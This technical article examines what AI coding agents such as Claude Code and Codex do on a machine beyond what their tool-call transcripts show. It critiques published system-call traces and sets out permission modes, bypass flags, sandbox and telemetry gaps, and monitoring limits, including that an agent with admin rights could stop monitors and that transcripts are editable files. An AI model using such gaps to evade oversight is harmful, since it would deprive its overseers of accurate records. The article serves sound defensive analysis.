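# What AI coding agents do on a computer that their tool-call transcripts do not show

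## How a tool call becomes activity on the machine

An AI coding agent is a program that connects a large language model to a developer's computer so that the model can search a code base, edit files, run commands and react to the results. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Most of these agents date from 2025, and developers adopted them quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15 to 20% of GitHub projects had adopted one to some extent.

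While an agent works, it shows its user a list of steps such as "read users.js" or "run npm test". The list leaves out most of what happens on the machine. A test run can open thousands of files, start dozens of programs and contact outside servers, but it appears as one entry. An operation is "hidden" here if it has no entry of its own, even if no one tried to conceal it.

### One call, step by step

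Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model has no access to the computer and only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format, often JSON, that contains a tool's name and parameters, in this case the shell tool and the string `npm test`. The harness parses the response to find the call, checks it against its permission settings, and asks the user for approval if the settings require it. It then starts a shell and passes it `npm test`.

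A program can open a file or reach the network only through a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat` opens a file and `connect` opens a network connection. The shell interprets `npm test`, creates a new process and calls `execve` to start npm. npm reads the "test" command from the project's `package.json` and starts another shell to run it. This second shell starts the test runner, which may start several worker processes, each of which loads libraries, configuration files and source code. The harness and all its descendant processes form a process tree.

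When the command ends, the harness sends the command's printed output, usually with an exit code, back to the model as the result of the call. The result doesn't list the files and processes involved, so the model has no better account of them than the user has. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer without a tool call.

Some tools run outside the harness in MCP servers. These are helper programs that use the Model Context Protocol to give the agent extra functions, such as querying a database or controlling a browser. The harness starts a local MCP server with a shell command when a session begins. The transcript (the record of messages, tool calls and results that the harness shows or saves) includes each request to the server and each reply, but not what the server does in between.

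### Sysdig's captured session

For *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) of Sysdig, a company that sells security monitoring, recorded the system calls made by Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. In one session, the agent went through its loop five times in 10 seconds. Each time, it started a new bash shell, which ran a single command and exited, and it contacted the model's API before the next round. The developer saw one response, while the kernel handled 64 `execve` events and several outbound HTTPS connections, and the process tree was several levels deep.

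That comes to about 13 program starts per command, which is believable for ordinary development tools. But Hernández and Lo Prete do not name the agent or the task, and they do not break down the 64 events, so readers cannot separate the starts that the commands needed from any that the harness made for its own purposes. The number of `execve` events is also only a rough count of program starts. A small launcher can replace itself with another program inside the same process, and some programs try one directory after another until they find the right file, which adds failed attempts to a raw count. Comparing 64 events with one response gives the most dramatic contrast available, and Sysdig, which offers its detection rules to paying customers, has a commercial reason to prefer it. A user who opened the full transcript would presumably find five tool calls, so it is fairer to compare 64 with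 five, although that still leaves most of the activity without an entry.

SyFI TraceLab, a public pool of Claude and Codex traces hosted at the University of Washington, contains 743,819 tool calls, of which 56.9% are shell commands. Claude tends to string small utilities together. Its shell calls name an average of 5.62 programs, and 84% name at least two. Codex shell calls name an average of 1.53 programs, and 29% name at least two.

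TraceLab counted these from the text of the commands, which produces both overcounts and undercounts. It counts every `echo` as a process, although bash normally runs `echo` internally without starting one, and `echo` alone makes up a quarter of the programs on Claude's side. It counts `npm` once, however many processes npm creates. Command text is good evidence of what the model asked for, but any number of processes it doesn't name may also have run.

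### Why the agent can read what the user can read

Unix-like systems attach a user identity to every process, which the kernel checks when the process tries to open a file. A new process inherits its parent's identity. If a developer starts an agent in a terminal, the harness, its shells and every program they start carry the developer's identity, so the kernel lets them read the developer's SSH keys, browser profile and unrelated projects. These processes have this access unless someone restricts it, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats it as a large and often overlooked attack surface.

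The accessible files include the agents' own credentials. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that the three agents keep API tokens and session data in predictable folders (`~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` and `~/.codex/`), which any process run by the same user can open.

Processes also inherit environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep keys and tokens in them. Linux exposes the starting set for each process as a file, `/proc/[pid]/environ`, where `[pid]` is the process number. One process can ordinarily read the environ file of another that belongs to the same user. The traces in the next section contain 752 attempts to open such files.

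A sandbox narrows these permissions. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a local machine runs by default in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits writing to the current workspace and temporary directories. The operating system enforces these limits, through Seatbelt on macOS and through `bwrap` and `seccomp` on Linux. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that built-in sandboxes are weak because the agent's own code enforces them inside the agent's own process. That objection is sound for permission prompts, but much weaker for restrictions that the kernel applies to every process below the shell. NVIDIA recommends such restrictions because they still cover a subprocess once it takes over and the application can no longer monitor it.

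Two gaps remain. First, the defaults that OpenAI lists cover writing and network access, which leaves reading broadly open. Second, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*, the sandbox setting applies to "model-generated shell commands", which are only part of the process tree. NVIDIA warns that hooks (commands that a user or project configures the harness to run at certain events) and MCP server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox.

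### Approval, and the flags that switch it off

Users see a call before it takes effect only at the approval prompt, and how often that prompt appears depends on the mode. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default in which every file write and bash command required approval. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code onward, unless a setting specifies another mode.

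The table draws on the current documentation, the fuller list of modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and OpenAI's page for Codex.

| Setting | What runs without a question to the user |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual (`default`) | File reads in the working directories and read-only shell commands |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and common file commands such as `mv` and `rm` inside the working directories |
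| Claude Code, `plan` | Reads, plus commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available |
| Claude Code, `auto` | Reads and most edits in the working directories directly; nearly everything else if the classifier approves |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Reads and pre-approved calls; the harness refuses the rest |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Everything, with a few exceptions such as the deletion of a home directory |
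| Codex, `read-only` with `on-request` | Reads |
| Codex, `workspace-write` with `on-request` | Reads, edits and commands inside the workspace |
| Codex, any sandbox with `never` | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Codex, `--yolo` | Everything, with no sandbox |

The flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` puts Claude Code into `bypassPermissions` mode. Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` also removes the prompt before dangerous deletions. The Codex flag `--yolo`, short for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, removes both the prompts and the sandbox. A Codex user can turn off only the prompts with `--ask-for-approval never`. Claude Code has separate settings for prompts and the sandbox, but they interact. By default, a command that fails inside the shell sandbox can be retried outside it, and `bypassPermissions` mode can approve the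 retry without a prompt.

These flags remove the pause for approval, but the harness still records each call in its transcript, so a session without prompts has no more hidden operations per call than one with them. The user does lose a chance to stop and ask what a command would do. It is unclear how much that chance helps, since NVIDIA warns that people who face many prompts start approving them without reading them.

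Sysdig sells a rule that raises an alert when an agent starts with one of the unsafe flags on its command line. The check takes little work and gives an early warning, but it would miss a user who sets `bypassPermissions` as the default in a personal settings file, because then no flag appears.

### What the harness saves and exports

Both harnesses save transcripts to disk, Claude Code as `.jsonl` files under `~/.claude/projects/` and Codex under the directory set by the `CODEX_HOME` variable. These are ordinary files, so a process running as the same user can change them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks the agent's attempts to write to session transcripts but lets it read them.

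An organisation that wants a central record can turn on agent telemetry, the event logs that the harness emits, usually in the OpenTelemetry format. Codex and Claude Code both leave this export off by default. Once configured, Codex can report API requests, approval decisions and tool results, with their duration, success and a snippet of output. Claude Code sends an event when a tool finishes, and Anthropic lists its fields: the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took, the size of the input and the result, and where the permission decision came from. The event includes the full text of the command only if the administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Even then, no field lists the processes that the command started or the files that they opened.

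An administrator can partly work around this by also enabling tracing, a feature still in beta. Claude Code then passes an identifier to its shell commands in an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. Only programs that use this variable can attach their own records to the same trace.

### Records from below the harness

Endpoint telemetry consists of the program starts, file accesses and network connections that the operating system or security software on the machine records independently of the harness. Much of the evidence in the cases that follow comes from two Linux mechanisms, ptrace and eBPF. With ptrace, one process stops another at its system calls and inspects them. The tracing program strace uses ptrace to print each call with its arguments and return value. eBPF lets an administrator load small verified programs into the kernel, where they record or block system events without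 stopping the process at every call. Falco, the detection tool behind Sysdig's rules, relies on eBPF.

Hernández and Lo Prete favour eBPF because the agent cannot influence it and because it covers the whole process tree, including the ancestry of each process. The first advantage depends on the privileges of the account the agent runs under. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can usually stop a monitoring program there, and so can an agent that obtains those rights. The second depends on recognising the agent's process at the top of the tree. Codex is a standalone program with its own path and Claude Code is a bundled program, but Gemini CLI runs as a script under Node.js, as many other programs do. A process called `node` could be Gemini CLI or any of those programs, and Sysdig had to work out how to identify each agent separately.

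Endpoint telemetry also does not include the request. It can show that a process opened `~/.ssh/config`, but not whether the user asked for this, a malicious comment in a source file led the model to do it, or a tool does it every time it starts.

### Three sources of hidden operations

Some of the activity comes from the harness itself, which reads settings and credentials, writes the transcript, starts MCP servers and communicates with the model's API. For example, if the model asks for `git reset --hard` or another command that would wipe out changes not yet committed, Claude Code first makes its own `git status` check, according to Anthropic's documentation, so that the classifier can weigh the potential loss. The process record then includes a git process that the model never requested. An organisation can also configure a script that fetches login headers for the telemetry export. Claude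 Code runs this script at start-up and, by default, every 29 minutes, whatever the user is doing.

Most of the unseen activity probably comes from side effects of visible commands, as in the earlier `npm test` example. `git commit` may run scripts that the project has installed as git hooks. `curl` reads `~/.curlrc`, and NVIDIA notes that a changed address in that file can redirect data to an attacker. A login shell runs the user's profile files before it runs the command, which Codex users can prevent by setting `allow_login_shell = false`. One edit to such a file can add side effects to commands that look the same as before. Claude Code restricts writes to many such files, including `.bashrc`, `.npmrc` and `.pre-commit-config.yaml`.

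Finally, the harness or a hook can rewrite a command after the model requests it and before it runs, so the transcript entry may differ from what ran (see "Shell commands that change before they run").

Housekeeping, side effects and rewritten commands can produce identical system calls. An investigator needs the parent process, the timing and copies of the command from more than one stage to tell which of them produced a given call, and often one of these pieces of evidence is missing.

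### Opened, read, sent to the model, sent elsewhere

It takes separate evidence to show that a program opened a file, that it read the contents, that the contents reached the model, and that they left the machine. Reports about coding agents often treat these four facts as one. For example, a test suite may load a project's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and API keys, without the contents reaching the model or leaving the machine.

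A successful `openat` call on `.env` shows that a program opened the file. The return value matters because programs routinely look for a configuration file in several places and most of those attempts fail, so a record that counts every attempt will include files that do not exist. Even a successful call does not show that the program read the file, since it may have opened the file only to check its size or type before closing it.

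The usual evidence that a program has read a file is a `read` call that returns a number of bytes. A program can instead map the file into its memory and use the contents without further system calls, so the absence of a `read` call doesn't prove that the file went unread. In the example, the test suite does read `.env` because it needs the values.

The contents reached the model only if the harness included them in its next request. If the tests pass and print "42 passed", the model receives that line but not the password, whereas if a test fails and prints its configuration, the model may receive the password along with the error message. Similarly, `grep` reads every file it is given but prints only the matching lines. System-call records are therefore poor evidence of what the model received. The transcript is better, and an administrator can also have Claude Code save the API requests,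 either in the event log, which cuts each body at 60 KB by default, or as untruncated files.

With a hosted model, any contents that reach the model have left the machine for the provider's servers. With a model that runs locally, which Codex supports through a program called Ollama, contents can reach the model without leaving the machine. Contents can also leave the machine without reaching the model, as when a test sends a key from `.env` to the service that issued it. Developers often want this, and the default rules of Claude Code's auto mode expressly allow the agent to read `.env` and send credentials to their matching API. A connection record gives the destination and perhaps the volume of data, but the traffic is nearly always encrypted, so the record usually does not show what was sent. A report that an agent opened a credential file and then contacted an outside server may therefore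 describe a theft or just the agent's normal loop. In Sysdig's session, a call to the model's API followed every command, whatever the command had read.

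## Two agents traced while editing one file

Sysdig did not name the agent or the task behind its count of 64 program starts. grith's *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex* gives both, along with software versions, tracing options and a breakdown of the files the agents opened. grith recorded the sessions in March 2026. The company makes a product that supervises coding agents' system calls. It had a commercial reason to lead with large numbers, because it was collecting registrations for the product's launch when the article appeared, and the article ends by recommending the product as the remedy. grith also published the test project and its analysis scripts, so others can repeat the work.

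### The task and the trace

The project was a small user-management service built with Node.js and the Express web framework. Its `POST /users` route created users without checking the input. grith asked each agent to validate the name, email and password and to return a 400 error with a description for each kind of failure. The change takes about 20 lines in one file, and both agents made it correctly.

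grith used Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex CLI 0.113.0 on one Ubuntu 24.04 machine, with a fresh copy of the project for each run. It ran Claude Code twice and found that the results agreed to within 0.5%. It gives no number of runs for Codex, although its remark that Codex opened no environ files "in either run" implies two.

grith ran both agents with nobody approving their actions. It started Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions -p`, where `-p` runs a single request without an interactive session, and Codex with `exec --full-auto`. These settings are not equivalent, because Codex still ran its commands in a sandbox. The difference probably matters little for the findings below, most of which concern start-up work and side effects that would not trigger an approval prompt in any mode.

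strace ran with the option `-f`, which follows every child process, and recorded five system calls: `open`, `openat`, `execve`, `connect` and `getdents64`, which lists a directory. grith left out `read` and `write` to keep the log manageable. The tool's manual page, *strace(1)*, advises care with inferences from a log that covers only some of the calls. That advice applies to two of grith's findings in particular, the environ files and the port that Codex used.

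### Nearly every file lay outside the project

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 17.9 s | 42.2 s |
| Unique files opened for reading | 2,779 | 303 |
| Unique files opened for writing | 10 | 20 |
| Files inside the project | 7 | 4 |
| Files outside the project | 2,782 | 319 |
| Directory listings | 368 | 750 |
| Unique subprocesses | 14 | 25 |

In both sessions, about 99% of the files opened were outside the project. Claude Code opened nine times as many files as Codex, which is the gap shown in grith's illustration. But Codex wrote to more files, listed twice as many directories and started a wider range of programs. The durations are a poor guide to normal speed because strace slows the programs it traces.

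grith attributes most of the 2,779 files to Claude Code's own infrastructure, such as its plugin cache, configuration files and the search for Node.js modules, and says that the absolute number is not the finding. Its other figures point to a different source. During the session, some process in Claude Code's tree went through the machine's whole process table. Apart from the environ files, it opened three more files for each process, called `stat`, `status` and `cmdline`, which hold the process's state, name and full command line. The table contained 752 processes. Three files each makes 2,256, and the 256 environ files that opened successfully bring the total to 2,512, or 90% of the 2,779.

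That would leave 267 files for everything else, slightly fewer than Codex's 303. The estimate assumes that grith counted files under `/proc` and that the three opens succeeded for every process. grith doesn't confirm either assumption, but it reports excluding only the agents' own installation files and failed calls. If the estimate is roughly right, the two agents touched a similar number of ordinary files, and one pass through the process table accounts for nearly all the difference.

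### Credential and configuration files

Both agents opened `~/.npmrc` once. This file holds the user's npm settings and often a token for publishing packages, which had nothing to do with the task. According to grith, each session ran npm once to check the project's dependencies, and npm reads the file every time it starts. `curl` reads `~/.curlrc` in the same way. The trace shows no sign that npm printed the token, which would have passed it to the model.

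The other counts are less alarming than they look. Claude Code's session opened `~/.gitconfig` 49 times and Codex's 47 times, because each session ran 16 to 18 git processes and each process looked up the user's settings separately. Programs looking up the current user opened `/etc/passwd` 20 times in Claude Code's session and 16 times in Codex's. grith lists this file under credentials that the task did not require, but on current Linux systems it contains account names and home directories, and the password hashes are in a separate file that ordinary users cannot open. grith concedes that a shell script that called git 16 times would produce similar numbers.

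Only Claude Code's session opened SSH files: `~/.ssh/config` twice and `~/.ssh/known_hosts` four times. `config` contains server names and connection settings, and `known_hosts` contains the public keys of servers the user has contacted before. grith's list of sensitive paths includes no private key. grith attributes the opens to git's communication with remote repositories, and the only such communication it describes is a plugin update that involved two repositories. One open of `config` and two of `known_hosts` per repository would give these counts. grith does not link the opens to the plugin update, but that link is more plausible than one to the validation task, which required no remote repository.

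Claude Code's session also opened `.git/HEAD` and `.git/config` in a larger repository that contained the test project. git searches upward from the current directory until it finds a repository, so any git command in that folder would have done the same. This matters to developers who keep several projects in one repository, because the parent's configuration can include URLs with embedded passwords. It is unclear why grith reports this only for Claude Code. Codex's session ran git about as often, and git would have searched upward too if its copy of the project was in the same place.

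### Mail, calendar and plugin updates

After the Claude Code session, grith found two new log files outside the project, for a Gmail MCP server and a Google Calendar server that the test machine's user had configured. Claude Code contacts every configured server before determining whether the task needs it, so a request to edit a route file also connects to the Gmail server.

The log files show that Claude Code tried to initialise the servers. They don't show that it read any mail, and grith does not claim that it did. grith also cites one of the session's three outbound connections, to an address in Google Cloud, as a sign that the MCP servers had connected. This part of the argument does not hold up. grith attributes two of the three connections to the plugin update and describes them as extra, which implies that the third was for the task itself and leaves none for Gmail and Calendar.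 The address does not identify a Google service anyway, because Google rents such addresses to other companies. In grith's later sessions, Claude Code looked up the name `mcp-proxy.anthropic.com`, which suggests that at least some of its MCP traffic goes through Anthropic.

The plugin update is easier to establish. Claude Code keeps copies of plugin catalogues, called marketplaces, as git repositories under `~/.claude/plugins/marketplaces/`. During the session, git created lock files in two of them, as it does when it changes a repository, and grith concludes that Claude Code was fetching updates while it worked on the task. A developer following the tool calls would not have seen this, although new plugin code can change how later sessions behave.

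### Codex's login shells

Codex ran each command in a login shell, so profile scripts ran first. On the test machine these were `/etc/profile` and every script in `/etc/profile.d/`, which set up things including command completion, language settings and the Flatpak package system. The scripts started `flatpak`, `getopt`, `getconf`, `tr`, `cut` and `wc`, and they ran `lsb_release`, which prints the name of the Linux distribution, five times. None of these programs was a tool call. They explain much of Codex's longer list of subprocesses, and perhaps some of its directory listings.

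Claude Code ran no profile scripts in this session. grith presents the environ scan as Claude Code's substitute for running them, calling the two "two different mechanisms for the same goal", which is to pick up the user's environment variables. Neither agent needs a special mechanism to do that.

### The environ scan

In the first run, grith counted attempts to open the environ files of 752 processes, from process number 1 upward, and 256 succeeded. In the second run, 254 of 756 succeeded. Codex made no attempts. The opened files included those of 56 processes from Firefox, 27 from terminals, 15 from VS Code, 13 from Zoom, 6 from Slack, and 11 from other Claude Code and Codex sessions.

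Both figures depend mainly on the machine. It happened to be running 752 processes, and 256 of them belonged to the user. On a server running 100 processes, the same scan would produce at most 100 attempts.

The first figure appears to contradict grith's method note, which says that the counts exclude failed calls, because 496 of the 752 attempts failed. Normally, strace logs a failed call with its error, and grith did not use the option that suppresses failures, so its raw log would have contained all 752 lines. Presumably grith made this count separately and did not adjust the note. The figure is credible, but the exclusion evidently does not apply to every number in the article.

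The word "reads" in the headline is a bigger problem, because grith did not trace `read`. According to Arch Linux's manual page */proc/pid/environ*, the kernel permits access to the file only after the same kind of check that it applies to ptrace, which is why most attempts on other users' processes failed. The 256 successes show that the process passed this check, and it very probably went on to read the files, but the log does not record what it did with the contents. grith has no evidence that any of these variables reached the model or left the machine, and it says that Claude Code was not stealing secrets.

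#### Inheritance does not require a scan

A program inherits its parent's environment variables when it starts, so grith is wrong to say that a program launched from a terminal "cannot read them any other way on Linux" than by walking through `/proc`. grith says Claude Code does this to get variables from the shell that started it, such as API keys exported in the user's `.zshrc`. grith's own test relied on inheritance. strace started the agents, and its manual page describes an option, `-E`, that adds variables to the inherited list or removes them before the traced program begins.

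The environ files would also be a poor place to look for the keys in grith's example. According to the Arch Linux page, they do not reflect changes a process makes after it starts. A shell runs `.zshrc` after it starts, so a key exported there does not appear in the shell's own environ file, though the shell does pass the key to any program it starts from then on. Jane Street's *inspecting the environment of a running process* shows the same limit with a small program that changes its own variables while it runs.

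The vendors' code is consistent with child processes inheriting environment variables in the ordinary way. One file in the *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's source, removes certain variables from the environment of child processes when Claude Code runs in GitHub Actions, an automated build service. According to a comment in the file, this stops a malicious instruction from extracting secrets through a shell command. The removal would be pointless if child processes did not receive the variables by default. In a commit message copied in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, Michael Bolin describes legitimate cases in which users expect the processes that Codex starts to inherit variables such as `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`.

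#### A process listing is more likely

The command `ps`, which lists running processes, is a better explanation. On Linux it reads `/proc`, including the `stat`, `status` and `cmdline` files that grith found alongside the environ files. Even when given a single process number, `ps -fp` opens the directories of all processes, at least in versions 5 to 7 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, according to Red Hat's *Why does the ps command iterate through all /proc/&lt;PID&gt;/ files*.

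Claude Code appears to use `ps` this way. Another file in the *source dump of claude code* contains a function that finds a process's parent, then the parent's parent, and so on for up to ten levels, running one `ps` command per level. A second function collects the command line of each of these processes. A third uses `pgrep`, a related tool, to find child processes. Each function looks up only processes related to Claude Code, but on a system where `ps` reads the whole process table, each lookup would read information about every process on the machine.

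Claude Code probably lists processes to recognise the user's editor. Anthropic's *Add Claude Code to your IDE* describes a setting that makes Claude Code detect the editor and pick the matching viewer for file changes. A harness can check the command lines of its parent processes to see whether VS Code started it. But the documentation doesn't explain how the detection works, and the file in the source dump doesn't include the code that calls these functions. VS Code's terminal also sets an environment variable that identifies it, so a harness could recognise at least this editor without listing processes. A recording in the next section shows that Claude Code lists processes on Windows too. This fits a general search for editors or related processes better than a workaround for reading variables on Linux.

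The explanation is partly incomplete because the `ps` commands in the source dump print parent process numbers and command lines, neither of which requires an environ file. `ps` normally needs these files only to display environment variables, as with `ps eww`, but early versions opened them for every process, whatever the user requested. The version on grith's machine may have done the same, but the evidence here does not establish it. It is also unclear whether the source dump matches Claude Code 2.1.72.

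grith's raw log could probably settle the question. With `-f`, strace labels the lines of a trace that involves several processes with their process numbers, so an investigator could see whether the harness opened the environ files itself or whether the opens came from a child that had just executed `ps`. grith's totals combine the whole process tree under the name "Claude Code". The answer would affect how serious the scan is. Variables that `ps` loads and discards disappear when `ps` exits a moment later, whereas variables that the harness reads could stay in its memory for the whole session.

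#### What the files could expose

The 256 files the scan opened may well have included keys or passwords, but the agent already had access to them because it ran under the user's identity.

grith singles out three processes of `gnome-keyring-daemon`, the program that stores passwords for the GNOME desktop. It says correctly that their environ files do not contain the stored passwords, but it argues that the address of the desktop's message bus, which they do contain, would help an attacker to query the keyring. Programs in a desktop session normally all receive this address at start-up, including terminals and anything launched from them. The agent would therefore have had it already, and the keyring's environ files would have given an attacker little that was new.

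### The connections to port 65535

grith also found that Codex's "API connections" went to port 65535, the highest possible port number, instead of port 443, which HTTPS normally uses. It warns that a firewall which permits only port 443 would silently break Codex, and that monitoring tools which look for HTTPS on that port would miss its traffic. The log does not support this warning, and the two calls may not have been connections at all.

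Before a program can open an HTTPS connection, it calls a C library to translate the server's name into numerical addresses. One name often has several, and the library has to choose which to try first. musl, a small C library for Linux, does this in *lookup_name.c*. If a lookup returns at least two addresses and any of them is IPv6, musl creates a UDP socket for each address and calls `connect` with 65535 as a placeholder port. It then checks which local address the kernel would use for that destination and closes the socket. Once it has done this for every address, it sorts the list. UDP has no opening handshake, so `connect` only records a destination inside the kernel and sends nothing over the network.

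strace prints the address and port for every `connect` call, but the protocol appears in the earlier `socket` call, which grith did not trace. A UDP call that sends nothing and a real TCP connection can therefore produce the same line in its log.

The two calls fit the musl explanation because they went to different addresses, both belonging to Cloudflare, the network company that carries OpenAI's API traffic. One would expect this if musl was ranking the results of a single lookup. The procedure also requires an IPv6 address among the results, but on a machine without an IPv6 connection, the call to that address would have failed, and grith excluded failed calls.

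The same exclusion could explain why the real HTTPS connections are missing. Network programs commonly open TCP connections in non-blocking mode, in which `connect` immediately returns the error code `EINPROGRESS` and the connection succeeds shortly afterwards. A filter that discards every negative return value would have removed these calls, including the connections that carried data, and kept the two UDP calls. It may also have removed some of Claude Code's connections, so grith's total of three for that session is unreliable.

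The explanation applies only if OpenAI built this version of Codex with musl, which grith does not discuss. Either way, a log without `socket` calls cannot show that HTTPS traffic went to port 65535, so it is not a reason for an administrator to change firewall rules. A new trace with strace's `%network` filter, which covers all network-related calls, would show whether HTTPS traffic goes to that port.

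### 339 opens of one credentials file

vmitro, in *I profiled Claude Code so you don't have to*, used strace for a different reason. Claude Code was using 1.6 GB of memory while idle, and vmitro wanted to know why. The session ran under the Windows Subsystem for Linux with an unspecified 2.1 version of Claude Code, which was carrying out git operations at the time. Unlike grith, vmitro traced `read`, `write` and `close` as well as `openat`, but attached strace only after the session had started.

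In 181 seconds, the traced processes opened `~/.claude/.credentials.json` 339 times, or about 1.9 times per second. The 433-byte file holds Claude Code's own login data and did not change during the trace. vmitro saw the opens arrive in batches of six. (The article also gives an interval of half a second, but 339 opens in batches of six is one batch about every three seconds.) The harness needs these credentials to contact the model, so the repeated opens look like wasteful programming, which is how vmitro reported them to Anthropic. The count is still useful to anyone who monitors developers' machines, because a rule that raised an alert each time a credentials file was opened would have produced 339 alerts in three minutes from the program that owns the file.

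vmitro's other figures show how easily counts of opens, `read` calls and complete readings of a file get mixed up, even when a trace includes `read`. The article says that Claude Code read its changelog 18 times per second. The underlying data are 683 `read` calls that returned 5.5 MB in 38 seconds, or about 8 KB per call. The file is 70 KB long, so one complete reading takes about nine calls, and the harness went through the file roughly twice per second.

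For two larger files, vmitro estimated the data read by multiplying each file's size by the number of times it was opened. This gave 9 MB per second for a 129 MB session file and 53 MB per second for a 111 MB debug log. But vmitro also found that Claude Code opened the debug log each time it added a line, then closed it again. If the 20 opens behind the larger estimate were for adding lines, Claude Code read none of the 111 MB, and the article's combined figure of 64 MB per second is far too high.

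### Sessions that only had to say "ok"

For its later *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, grith replaced the programming task with a request to reply with the single word "ok", so that everything it recorded was start-up behaviour. It ran Claude Code 2.1.250 and Codex 0.149.1 five times each from a cold start, in the same repository on the same machine. It recorded these runs with its own supervisor's audit log instead of strace.

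| Median per session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Program starts | 4 | 111 |
| Network name lookups | 12 | 26 |
| Sockets recorded as listening | 0 | 12 |
| Attempts to set up io_uring | 0 | 9 |
| Directories created | 3 | 1 |
| Files deleted | 2 | 0 |

Codex now has the larger number, the reverse of the March result. This is partly because grith measured something different. The March headline was about files, whereas this table excludes file opens.

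Most of Codex's program starts were `lsb_release -a`, which the five sessions ran 112, 92, 104, 88 and 96 times. grith calls these runs waste and notes that they send no data off the machine. grith could not find the cause. It checked the user's `.bashrc`, `.bash_profile` and `.profile`, none of which mentions the command, but it does not report checking `/etc/profile.d/`, whose scripts it had blamed for the five `lsb_release` runs in March.

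Those system-wide scripts could account for some of the `lsb_release` runs, because Codex started seven login shells per session, but not all of them. The first run came 63 milliseconds after the session began, well before the first login shell at about 700 milliseconds, and roughly half of the runs fell within the first second. Codex or a library it uses was probably looking up the operating system's name repeatedly. A library that looks up the distribution each time the program identifies itself to a server would produce this pattern, although grith has no evidence for that cause.

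The seven login shells create a security risk that the repeated lookups don't. If an attacker had modified one of the user's profile scripts, Codex would have run the modified script seven times in a session that needed no shell commands. Claude Code started no login shells in its session.

The 12 listening sockets were all set to use any free port, as programs often do for temporary internal communication, so grith does not call them 12 open services. io_uring is a Linux mechanism that lets a program put its requests in a shared queue, so the individual operations do not appear as separate system calls. grith's supervisor blocked all nine attempts to set it up. A program may try again after being blocked, so Codex might make fewer attempts on a machine without the supervisor.

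Codex also ran `npm exec` for a package from Playwright, a tool that controls web browsers, and looked up the address of the npm registry. grith does not know why. The user may have configured a Playwright MCP server, which Codex would start at the beginning of every session. In that case the fetch would reflect this user's settings more than Codex's own behavior.

#### A lookup blamed on the wrong session

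grith's first analysis of these runs contained an error, which it found before publication. The script selected all events that fell between the start and end time of a test session. Another agent session was running on the same machine at the time, and the script attributed that session's network lookups to the agent under test, including a lookup of an unrelated company's domain. The corrected script finds the event that marks the start of a session and then follows that session's identifier. grith describes the correction as "the difference between a measurement and an accusation".

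The risk is high with coding agents because developers often run several at once. At least 11 other Claude Code and Codex processes were running on the machine used in March during the test. Running strace with `-f` avoids this error because it records only the process it started and that process's descendants.

Even with the corrected method, grith could not attribute two lookups in Claude Code's sessions, both for a host that collects logs for Datadog, a monitoring company. The lookups may have come from Claude Code or from another tool that the user had configured.

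### Whether newer versions still scan

The supervisor records file operations, but grith published no counts of file opens from the "ok" sessions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Claude Code still opened environ files 178 releases after version 2.1.72, going by the version numbers. They also cannot tell whether `ps` was among the four programs that Claude Code started, because grith does not name them.

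vmitro's trace is independent of grith, but it began after start-up, when the scan would already have finished if it happens only once. The March headline appeared again on 28 August 2026, in a series by Dan, in *Watching what AI coding agents actually do*, with the same figures of 752 and 256. Since these numbers depend on how many processes are running, a new measurement would almost certainly have produced different ones, so the headline repeats the old result. The scan therefore rests on two runs of one version on one machine, and these sources leave open whether current versions of Claude Code still perform it.

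## Three records of the same session

grith's traces showed which files and programs the agents used, but not what the model had asked for. Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, recorded both. Holmwood, a researcher at the security company Origin, ran Claude Code 2.1.222 to 2.1.228 on Windows and captured three records of each session: the network traffic between the harness and the model, the harness's agent telemetry, and the operating system's process events.

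Holmwood wrote prompts designed to make the three records disagree, to find out whether they could. Most of the results therefore show that a kind of disagreement is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. The exception is a group of programs that the harness started on its own, which appeared in every capture.

### What each record contains

For the network record, Holmwood sent Claude Code's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that can decrypt HTTPS connections from software that trusts mitmproxy's certificate. An organisation would find this setup hard to maintain, because agents change their protocols often and some programs accept only the certificate they expect. The agent telemetry went to a small receiver on the same machine.

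The process events came from Event Tracing for Windows, the logging system built into Windows. When a program starts, the system records its process number, its parent's process number and its full command line. The log covers the whole machine, so a session with a single tool call produced about 900 events. These include program starts, program exits and entries for processes already running when the capture began.

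| | Network traffic | Agent telemetry | Process events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the tool call | Yes | Yes | No |
| User's prompt | Yes | If switched on | No |
| Command | As the model wrote it | The same text, if switched on | As each program received it |
| Command's output | Yes, in the next request to the model | Size only | No |
| Permission decision | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Parent of each process | No | No | Yes |

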